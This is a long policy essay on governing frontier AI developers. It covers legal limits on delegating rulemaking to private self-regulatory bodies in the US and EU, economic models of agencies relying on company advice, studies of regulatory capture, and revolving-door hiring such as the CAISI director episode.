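An AI self-regulatory organisation (SRO) could lawfully draft the rule against models that help novices build biological weapons and choose the rule's pass mark. The supervising agency would have to approve the rule before it took effect, and be able to reject a pass mark simply because it thought the mark too lenient. Thomas's plan meets both conditions. His limits on how the supervisor may edit rules are probably acceptable too, because they restrict its edits to the SRO's assigned subjects but still let it disagree about policy within them.

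Inspections are riskier. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, an SRO that could demand a developer's records on its own authority would be exercising executive power, and a later right of appeal would not make that lawful. Thomas accepts that the SRO could not lawfully have exclusive power to enforce the rules. He would let the supervisor enforce them directly too, and expects the supervisor to handle suspensions and large fines while the SRO conducts most examinations. That resembles the SEC's position, but a cautious drafter would also let the supervisor stop or take over any investigation.

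An order blocking a release resembles an expulsion from FINRA, so the agency should review it before it takes effect. During the review, the law must either keep the model off the market, which could cost the developer a lot of money if the finding is mistaken, or allow the release and expose the public to a model that has failed its test. Congress could set a short deadline for the review, but the agency can meet it only if it has people who can read the test results.

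The Cato Institute thinks this undermines the case for self-regulation, because the supervision that makes a private regulator lawful also brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. This happened in securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC planned to let the stock exchanges take the lead while it kept its own powers in reserve, but in 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress put far more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions under federal review. For AI, Cato would leave research, testing and auditing to competing private bodies. An agency would make any decision that compels disclosure, imposes a penalty or stops a release, or would promptly review it before it took effect.

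Licensed verifiers can fit this division more easily than an SRO. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that accredited verifiers might one day add to the government's own examinations, while government "alone imposes every binding consequence". The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Its verifiers report and make recommendations, and the Commerce Secretary decides whether to suspend a model.

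Hadfield's regulatory market is more open to legal challenge, because her verifiers would write the technical requirements that developers have to meet. If no agency approved those requirements, a court might treat them as private lawmaking. The scheme's defenders could point to developers' choice of verifier and the government's power to set the goal and revoke licences, but a developer that rejected every verifier's terms would still face a penalty. An agency could reduce the legal risk by approving each verifier's requirements, though this would sacrifice some of the speed and variety that Hadfield wants from competition.

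The White House accord avoids the doctrine altogether, because it gives nobody legal power over anyone else.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, Congress could combine public authority, expertise and some distance from politics in a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the reasoning probably extends to any commission that issues binding regulations, decides cases against private parties or sues in the government's name. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because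 of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator could hardly claim.

The ruling makes little difference to CAISI or to the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, because officials of an ordinary department never had a commissioner's protection from dismissal. It does matter to anyone who wanted an independent AI commission. Because of it, Thomas relies instead on an SRO's board, which the president cannot dismiss.

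This works only in part, because the nondelegation doctrine requires the board to answer to an agency and *Slaughter* puts the head of that agency under the president's control. A president who disliked a safety rule could have the agency reject or rewrite it. The board would still keep its staff, choose what to propose and be free to object in public. That independence is worth having, especially after the White House stopped CAISI from publishing.

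Even the board's protection is in dispute. The Constitution's Appointments Clause says that the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint officers of the United States. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA already violates this clause because its staff enforce federal law without having been appointed this way. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about the horseracing Authority. It asked whether the federal government had created the corporation by special law, for governmental purposes, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority was a Delaware corporation that chose its own board, so the court treated it as private.

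The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that calling an organization private should not matter if its directors hold significant federal power. Otherwise, it argues, Congress could escape constitutional limits by chartering companies. The Fifth Circuit answers that the nondelegation doctrine prevents this, since a private body can't lawfully hold unsupervised power.

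Congress would therefore have to design an AI SRO carefully. Letting the government appoint the board would help show that the SRO is subordinate, as it did for the FCC's company. But if Congress also created the SRO by statute, a court might treat it as part of the government, and the president might then be able to dismiss its directors.

Congress can still make a public agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. Such rules restrain a president without protecting anyone from being fired, but they also make it easier for an agency to do nothing.

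### The Meroni doctrine

The European Court of Justice set a stricter rule in 1958, in *Meroni v High Authority*. The High Authority, the forerunner of today's European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that kept the price of scrap metal down by charging steelmakers a levy. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy it was charged. The court held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and must be able to review their use strictly against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own.

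The High Authority could refuse to approve some of the two bodies' decisions, but the judges did not consider that enough. It had also told the judges that it adopted the bodies' figures and could not add anything to them, which counted against it. An American court applying *Consumers' Research* would pay more attention to whether the agency had the last word.

The Court has since relaxed the doctrine for public agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling in emergencies, because the law defined that power precisely and courts could review its use. The limits still matter for private bodies, so the AI Act does not openly give industry power to make rules. Companies contribute their expertise through technical standards and a code of practice, both formally voluntary.

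### Standards and the code of practice

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, any company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough.

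In 2016 the Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law even though private bodies write them, and pointed to the Commission's control of the process. The Commission can decline to publish a reference to a standard, and can write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate. That makes it the formal decision-maker, but the drafters still decide what phrases like "appropriate accuracy" require in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that employees of companies and consultancies made up more than half of the committee writing the AI standards. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, but most charities and universities cannot. The process is also slow, and the committee missed its original deadline of April 2025.

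For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice, which developers can rely on to show compliance until a standard exists. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs, and they, rather than industry, drafted the text between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts, and model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the finished code as adequate on August 1, 2025.

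Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, objected that the workshops gave developers privileged access. There was reason to hold them, because only the developers could say which safeguards were workable inside their systems, but other participants could not easily check or answer what they said there. Civil-society groups also complained that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. Organisations of authors and publishers thought the copyright chapter was too weak.

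The developers wanted different changes. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that parts of the code departed from EU copyright law or could expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta's refusal suggests that the largest companies did not dictate the text, though complaints from both sides do not prove that the chairs found the right balance.

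A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show compliance another way. Developers therefore had good reason to care about the wording of a voluntary document, and officials had reason to want drafters who understood it and did not work for the companies.

### Approving a draft without understanding it

Consumers' Research also argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the private company's figures. The Supreme Court replied that it is enough if a recommendation cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The Court had practical reasons for not counting rejections. An agency that rarely disagrees may be careless, but it may also have settled its differences with the private body informally beforehand, or given that body such a narrow task that there is little to dispute.

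The FCC's case was easy because much of the company's work was arithmetic and the FCC had written the formulas for the subsidies. Setting a pass mark for a biological-weapons test requires far more judgement. A court might treat the two differently, since the justices stressed that the company made no policy. But the coal boards in *Sunshine Anthracite* also used judgement when they proposed prices for a whole industry, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because an agency could overrule them.

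Other rules of American administrative law require an agency to give reasons for a regulation and answer serious objections. These rules help when a rival company or a university knows enough to object. If the evidence is confidential test data, few outsiders know enough, and the private body's staff could draft both the rule and the agency's reasons for it. *Meroni* goes further by requiring the authority to make the choice its own, but a European court would mostly see the Commission's written assessment and would have trouble telling whether Commission officials understood the tests.

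Suppose an SRO proposes that a model may be released as long as novices who use it complete no more than twice as many steps towards a weapon as novices without it. None of the supervising agency's officials knows whether "twice" is a cautious limit or a reckless one, so they approve it. The rule is still lawful because the agency has every power the courts require, since it can reject the number, replace it or enforce the rule itself.

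## Whether relying on a company's advice gives it power over the outcome

The officials who approved "twice" may have acted sensibly, since they knew nothing about the tests and could easily have chosen a worse number themselves. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turned this observation into a theory of who really makes decisions in firms and bureaucracies. It traces "real authority", meaning de facto authority, to differences in information.

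### Why officials approve what they cannot judge

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes a project. Each tries to find out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails and the agent succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because some projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. The agent therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E) × e.

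Suppose an agency can work out the right pass mark itself in 30 percent of cases and relies on the company's advice in the rest. If the company knows which mark it wants in 90 percent of cases, it decides the outcome in 63 percent (0.7 × 0.9), even though the agency could legally overrule it every time. How much the public loses depends on how closely the company's aims match the agency's. If the company's preferred mark gives the public half the benefit of the best one on average, the public gets 61.5 percent of the possible benefit. If it gives nine-tenths, the public gets 86.7 percent.

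Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that strengthen the agent, and most of them exist in Washington. An overloaded principal has little time for each proposal, and CAISI has $10 million a year to test every frontier model. Urgency has the same effect, and under Executive Order 14409 a developer gives the government 30 days at most. Dividing control among several superiors also helps the agent, and the White House, the NSA and the Commerce Department have all been involved in model testing. Aghion and Tirole note that the outside examiners of a doctoral thesis usually have to accept it if they only get involved once they receive it. Testers who first see a model a month before its release are in a similar position, which is an argument for supervisors who follow a company all year.

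A principal who learns more also gives the agent less reason to look for good projects, because she overrules him more often. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty 2017) applies a similar idea to regulators. In its model, the agency has no expertise of its own and can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears the agency will use the results against it.

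An AI company might likewise run fewer tests for dangerous capabilities if each bad result led to a new restriction. A law can require the tests, but it cannot easily make a company search thoroughly for them. McCarty's main result also depends on the assumption that the agency can learn only from the firm. AISI is a partial exception because it runs its own tests.

### Advice from a company that wants a looser rule

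An agency can ask a company for its knowledge and still make the decision itself. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker learns from an expert with an interest in the outcome. If the expert revealed the exact truth, the decision-maker would act on it in a way the expert dislikes. In equilibrium, the expert therefore reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

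A worked example helps compare relying on a company's advice with other ways of using its knowledge. An agency must decide how strict the safeguards on a model should be, on a scale from 0, the loosest rule that could ever be right, to 1, the strictest. The right strictness, s, depends on facts that only the company knows, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The company wants a looser rule, s − b, where b is 0.2, because it pays for the safeguards but would not suffer all of the harm they prevent. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and s, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

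With no information, the agency should choose 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

If the agency asks the company and cannot check the answer, the company can credibly tell it only whether s is above or below 0.9. The agency then sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.95 if s is above 0.9 and 0.45 if it is below. When s is exactly 0.9, the company wants a rule of 0.7, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.45 when s is lower and 0.95 when s is higher, so it has no reason to lie. The expected loss is 1/48 + b², or 0.061. The advice helps the agency, but nine times out of ten the agency learns only that s is below 0.9.

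The agency could instead let the company write the rule. The company would always choose s − 0.2, even when that puts the rule below 0, looser than any correct rule could be. The rule would always be off by 0.2, so the loss would be b², or 0.040. This is about a third less than the loss with advice, because the company uses everything it knows when it writes the rule but withholds most of it when it only advises.

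Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. This holds beyond the example, where delegation is better as long as b is below about 0.29. The result is the strongest theoretical argument for industry-run rules, and it does not assume that companies are honest or public-spirited.

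However, it does not justify unlimited delegation. Suppose the law sets a floor of 0.2 and lets the company choose any rule at or above it. When s is below 0.4, the company would prefer a rule below the floor, so it chooses 0.2. For higher values of s, it still chooses s − 0.2. The expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.029, over a quarter less than with full delegation.

To set this floor, the legislature doesn't need to know anything about the particular model, only roughly how biased the company is. Even a poor guess does little harm. The best floor equals the bias, b, but a floor of 0.1 would still give a loss of only about 0.031, and a floor of 0.3 about 0.032. Only a floor above 0.4 would be worse than none.

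Finally, suppose the agency has a test of its own that shows only whether s is above or below 0.5. It ignores the company and sets the rule at 0.75 if s is above 0.5 and at 0.25 if s is below. The expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.021. Even this crude test gives a smaller expected loss than advice, delegation, or delegation above a floor, because its errors do not all favour the company.

### How much expertise the state needs

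A better test would sort s into more bands. With n equal bands, the agency chooses the midpoint of the band containing s and is wrong by at most 1/(2n). Its average squared error is 1/(12n²). Full delegation gives a squared error of b², so the test is more accurate on average when n exceeds 1/(b√12), or about 0.29/b.

| Company's bias (b) | Loss with no information | Loss with unverifiable advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with delegation above a floor of b | Bands a test needs to beat full delegation |
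|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 1 (no test) |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 6 |

The closer the company's interests are to the public's, the more expertise the state needs before it should take the decision back. When b, the gap between those interests, is 0.05, an agency whose test has five bands should still leave the rule to the company. When b is 0.3, the company's advice is useless, and even an agency that knows nothing does better by setting the rule itself than by giving the company full control over it.

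A government should therefore rely on companies more for some decisions about a model than for others. Companies and the public probably want nearly the same thing from the format of an incident report, so companies could write that standard even if officials understood the subject fairly well. Their interests differ much more over how much risk of a catastrophe to accept, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much the public loses. Even a rough government test may be good enough to justify the government making that decision itself.

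The government can also combine testing with delegation. When b is 0.1, the two-band test alone gives a loss of 0.021, compared with 0.010 under full delegation. But the agency can use the test result to set the floor, at 0.1 for models in the lower band and 0.6 for models in the upper one, and let the company choose above it. The loss then falls to about 0.007, lower than with either the test alone or a single floor. An agency that knows much less than the company can still improve the outcome by limiting the company's choices.

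The supervisor of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) can veto its rules but doesn't set a floor for them. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent who fears a veto proposes what he thinks the principal will accept, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows. Yet American law requires the supervising agency to make the final decision. A published floor would reduce this problem, since the SRO would know in advance what the agency would reject.

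Dessein also found that the principal should sometimes hand the decision to an intermediary. In the example with b at 0.2, suppose the intermediary is a board that knows no more than the agency but prefers a rule 0.15 looser than s. The company is more open with this board than with the agency because the board's views are closer to its own. The expected loss is 0.038, slightly lower than under full delegation. This gives some support for an SRO board that mixes industry and independent members, but a simple floor reduces the loss much more.

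Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that giving an agent control over one decision can improve the agent's advice on another if the two are complementary, meaning that doing more of one makes it more worthwhile to do more of the other. How closely a company monitors its models and how many people it employs to act on the alerts are probably complementary, so the agency might get franker advice about monitoring if it left the staffing to the company. Sharing control makes the advice worse when one activity can replace the other, as strict testing before release can partly replace monitoring afterwards.

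### What the example leaves out

In the example, the agency and the company meet only once. Real companies return with a new model every few months, and a company that misled officials about its last model will find them harder to persuade about the next. This gives companies more reason to be honest, but only if officials eventually discover the truth. They may not find out that a safeguard was too weak if nobody has tried to exploit it.

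The agency can also ask several companies and compare their advice, though this helps much less when all of them want to weaken the rule. If a company instead wants a rule stricter than the public needs, perhaps to keep out new competitors, b is negative and the law should set a ceiling on the rule rather than a floor.

In the example, lying carries no penalty. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of such advice assume either that the expert can say anything, as Crawford and Sobel do, or that he can withhold information but cannot lie. A law can move a company from the first situation towards the second by demanding raw test results, penalising false statements and protecting whistleblowers. Officials can also treat a refusal to show a test result as a bad sign, but only if they know the company ran the test.

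People may also be more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments based on Crawford and Sobel's model. As predicted, participants passed on less information when their interests diverged from the listener's, but their messages consistently revealed more than the model predicts. This probably doesn't carry over fully to companies, because several lawyers may review a company's statement to a regulator.

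The public test in the example is free, but in reality each improvement costs money and brings a smaller benefit than the one before. Going from two bands to three reduces the loss by 0.012, and from three to four by only 0.004. A government should therefore buy a crude test before it pays for a fine one, though even the crude test may be expensive.

The biggest gap may be that nobody knows b, how far a company's interests differ from the public's. Officials can't observe it, and the company has good reason to understate it. Studies of how companies influence policy can give some idea of it, but they measure the pressure companies apply more easily than the effect of that pressure on the rules.

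### Burying the regulator in information

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies gain control of a rule by supplying too much information, whereas Crawford and Sobel's expert gains by revealing too little. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and commenters don't have to be brief or relevant. Well-funded companies can send a stream of letters, technical memoranda, petitions and appeals. Officials spend their time answering these, while groups with less money lose track of the argument and drop out.

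Information capture in this sense can happen even to an agency with honest officials who are determined to resist it, and Wagner argues that it can happen even when companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. An official who ignores a company's technical objection risks losing in court when the company raises it again, so the safest course is to consult the company before publishing a draft. One employee of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the relationship as "We help them; they help us."

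Wagner's preliminary figures show how one-sided these early contacts can be. For each rule on hazardous air pollutants, the EPA recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry before it published a proposal, compared with nine with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. The figures cover only the contacts that officials chose to record. They also do not show that the final rules were too weak, since industry had more of the facts that the EPA needed. But officials who rarely hear from public-interest groups will find it hard to notice what industry has left out.

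Wagner expects information capture mainly in rules that are too technical to attract public attention. AI gets plenty of attention, and a law that let companies release dangerous models without testing would make the news. But the pass mark for a biological-weapons test probably wouldn't make the news, and few outsiders could judge it if it did. So the public could watch a regulator closely, and the regulator could still depend on companies for the details that determine how strict its rules are.

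Some of Wagner's remedies don't require officials to know as much as the companies. Courts could defer more to an agency that had heard from a balanced range of groups. Congress could pay for an advocate to represent people who are missing from the discussion, and could make participants keep their submissions short. Wagner would also let expert officials draft some policies before any interest group could lobby or sue them. This suits AI well, because an agency that has its own draft can ask companies what is wrong with it instead of asking them what the rule should say. But it only works if some officials can write a sensible draft.

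### Studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues' interviews from early 2024 give an idea of how experts saw the industry's influence before the current laws and proposals existed. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten and the management of information in nine. Influence over the media came up in seven, as did the high status of AI companies, which can make officials too ready to trust them.

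These counts reflect what informed people had noticed, so they don't measure which channel changed policy the most. Agenda-setting still matters, because a company that keeps a question off the agenda doesn't have to win an argument about it. Public testers can correct for this only if they are allowed to investigate risks that the companies would rather not discuss. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in civil society as well as government, and funding AI research from outside the industry.

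In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure influence through the news. They used earlier research and press reports to list 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture, then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. A group of experts had collected 25 of the articles for their relevance to the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two team members read each article separately, then agreed on which mechanisms it contained.

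The study found 249 instances of influence across 89 of the articles. The most common types included companies' attempts to shape public debate and reports of companies breaking existing laws or interpreting them very generously. In 49 articles, someone also tried to justify the influence. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. The claim that lawmakers do not understand the technology, which is the premise of the case for industry-run rules, was much rarer.

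These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that the experts had collected but only 3 percent of the Reuters sample. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. Their discussions corrected some plain mistakes, but another team might well have reached different totals.

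The list is also much broader than capture as most economists understand it. It includes ordinary lobbying, private meetings, exaggerated claims about products and lawbreaking. A company that ignores a privacy law has not captured the regulator, though letting it do so for years may indicate a problem with the regulator. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any rule, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their study shows that news reports describe many attempts at influence, but not which attempts succeeded.

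*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked at what organisations send to regulators. It covered 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information issued by ten US federal agencies, excluding very short comments and copies from mass campaigns. The researchers used a language model to extract the evidence that each comment cited.

Companies do not appear to be overwhelming agencies with research, because their comments cite less of it than other organisations' comments do. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while companies mostly cited websites. Companies were also no more likely than other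 commenters to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil-society groups and 10 businesses, made over half of all citations of a commenter's own work.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, which helps correct the picture of companies burying officials under studies. However, citations measure knowledge that is already public, and a frontier developer's advantage lies in what it has not published. One paragraph about an unreleased model could influence an official more than a hundred references. The contacts that worried Wagner also take place mostly before an agency publishes a draft, so most of them fall outside a study of public comments.

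It is also unclear how much comments matter. Many of the 40 proposals have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect of the evidence. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often answered well-resourced groups carefully but rejected their requests. Other research that Tran and colleagues review finds that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do.

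None of these studies measures how far an AI rule differs from the one that well-informed, disinterested officials would have written, which is what matters most. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, explains why this difference is hard to measure even in older industries. The failure to prevent BP's 2010 oil spill looks like a clear case of capture, because the regulator plainly failed and the industry had considerable influence over it. An agency that merely adopts a policy the companies like is much harder to judge, since the policy may also be right.

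### Capture as an argument against regulating

A company that wants no rules can argue that every AI regulator will end up serving the largest developers, so there is little point in creating one. Some people call it "reverse regulatory capture" when an industry warns about capture to block regulation it dislikes.

People outside the industry also make this argument. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes laws written specially for AI, partly because of the risk of capture. He argues that a few large companies stand to gain a lot from shaping such a law, while its burden is spread thinly across a public with little reason to organise. He therefore expects companies like Google to influence the rules meant to restrain them, and would rather rely on courts and the general law of fraud, injury and contract.

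Ball raises the same worry about a central AI regulator and adds that groups other than AI companies might also capture it. AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, and people who work in education, finance and health care. These groups could press the agency to hold back useful products, whatever the effect on safety. That danger is real for an agency that governs every use of AI, but smaller for one that deals only with catastrophic risks, because a lawyer gains little from stricter tests of whether AI can help make biological weapons.

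Dickinson's argument overlooks how much power companies have when there is no regulator. Without a rule, each developer chooses its own safeguards. This is full delegation in the worked example, where even a roughly placed floor did better. Dickinson could answer that the courts already provide a floor, but they do so only for harm a company can pay for.

His case is stronger against a law that companies want in order to exclude competitors. A captured agency could then be worse than none, since small firms would bear the cost and the public would be no safer. But this is only one form of capture. Moss and Carpenter write that capture is neither absolute nor one-dimensional, and that the old account of powerful firms buying regulators to keep out rivals describes the modern world poorly. If capture comes in degrees, evidence that companies have some influence is a reason to limit it, and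 a reason to have no regulator only in extreme cases.

Companies have an interest whether they ask for regulation or oppose it, so both positions deserve the same suspicion. Officials can judge a company's sincerity by whether its position changed when its interests did, and by whether its proposal would make it easier for them to check what it tells them. They can often check the facts without considering motives. For example, an official with access to developers' training records could check David Sacks's warning about small companies.

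## Whether staff hired or borrowed from AI companies serve the public

An official who can interpret an AI developer's training records probably learned to do so while working for a developer. A government can hire such people, borrow them for a year, take their advice for free, or send its own staff into a company to learn. These arrangements differ in how much the person stands to gain by pleasing a company.

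### Hired, borrowed or lent

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a company | The company or the government | Government | Returns to the company |
| Permanent hire | Government | Government | Stays, or leaves for a job of their choice |
| Fixed-term fellowship | Government or a charity | Government | Looks for a new job, often in industry |
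| Unpaid adviser | Their regular employer | The adviser | Never left the company |
| Government staff posted to a company | Government | Usually the company | Returns to government |

A secondment leaves the strongest tie to the company, because the company will decide the person's next promotion and may pay their salary during the secondment. US criminal law normally forbids anyone outside government to pay federal officials for their official work. Congress made an exception in section 1599g of title 10, which lets a company keep paying an employee it lends through the Defense Department's talent exchange. But the employee may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that has commercial value to that company. In a team that tests AI models, such a rule would bar a borrowed engineer from seeing any competitor's unreleased models.

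Other governments run general schemes that an AI regulator could copy. According to von Knebel, Britain brings finance professionals into government departments on secondment, and the Build Canada Exchange aims to place 50 outsiders from technology, finance, science and other fields in the Canadian public service. Singapore also sends its own civil servants to work in companies. A civil servant on such a posting has no shares to protect and brings what they learn back to government, but the company chooses what to show them and may offer them a job.

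AISI employs its experts directly, though some of them treat the work as a "tour of duty". Nobody has promised them their old jobs back, but they know which companies are hiring and might work for one next. Britain's Business Appointment Rules let the government delay a civil servant's next job, or attach conditions to it, for up to two years after they leave.

The European Union's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider and to publish a declaration of their interests. This makes the panel's warnings more credible but excludes the company staff who know the newest models best.

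Unpaid advisers keep their company jobs and salaries. Von Knebel gives the example of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of the group's "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". It could only advise, but because it left the red lines out, the Commission did not have to reject them.

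### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but replaced him within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

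These accounts differ on whether Burns ever really held the job, but not on the reason, because the department gave none. The timing makes the Post's explanation plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser until March, was a venture capitalist, so the administration did not object to industry experience in general. It seems to have distrusted Anthropic in particular, perhaps more because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon than because of any conflict of interest. Neither account mentions a specific conflict, such as owning Anthropic shares.

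If Burns had a conflict, he could have sold any shares and stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. But staying out can keep a director from important work. Two months later, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that Fall was behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access. Burns should not have led those talks because he knew the company so well, though that knowledge would have been useful in them.

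Fall's experience was in government and universities. He has a doctorate in neuroscience, spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months and gave no public explanation, so his departure does not prove that the job needed someone from the AI industry.

The episode probably did more harm to recruitment. An engineer considering leaving an AI company for CAISI now knows that the White House may hold their old employer against them. Someone with Burns's background might be safer one level down, as head of testing, where a colleague could take over any case involving their former employer.

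People also move from government to the companies. Dean Ball, who helped shape the administration's early AI policies, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to work on its frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). A year earlier he had published his plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits. There is no evidence that he wrote it with a job in mind. One career cannot show whether the prospect of a company job changes what officials do, but studies of hundreds of officials can.

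### Officials with an eye on the next job

US patent examiners decide whether an inventor gets a patent, and they deal mostly with the inventor's law firm. Many later join such firms. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can make up to $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that went on to hire them. They could not have picked the easy applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random. These patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often.

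To test whether examiners had just come to admire firms that sent in good work, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, where the examiner might also have applied for a job. Grant rates for those firms were also higher, by 6.2 to 11 percent. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. This looks like examiners keeping their options open, which requires no secret deal.

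Among SEC lawyers in one study, the toughest were those who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined firms in the middle of a ranking of these specialist firms, the cases of those who joined firms in the top quarter had 28 percent higher damages. They were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

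Both results can be true because the employers wanted different things. A firm that fights the SEC wants a lawyer who knows how to win such cases, and a lawyer can best show this by winning them in public. A patent firm can see on a patent's cover page which examiner handled its client's application, and the supervisor's approval was mostly a formality, so an examiner could be generous at little risk. Contacts mattered at the SEC too. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington, near senior officials, or joined a firm with many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that the SEC had filed, so their data would not include investigations that a lawyer quietly dropped.

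The studies also make different comparisons. The SEC study mostly compares one lawyer with another, while the patent study compares how the same examiner treated different firms. Comparing staff with each other could miss favouritism towards a single company. For example, a government tester might examine one model from each of five companies while hoping to join one of them. She finds eight serious flaws in that company's model and 12 in each of the others, an average of 11.2. A colleague with no such hopes finds ten in each. The first tester looks tougher than her colleague, even though she favours one company. Comparing how she treated each company, as the patent study does with examiners, would reveal this.

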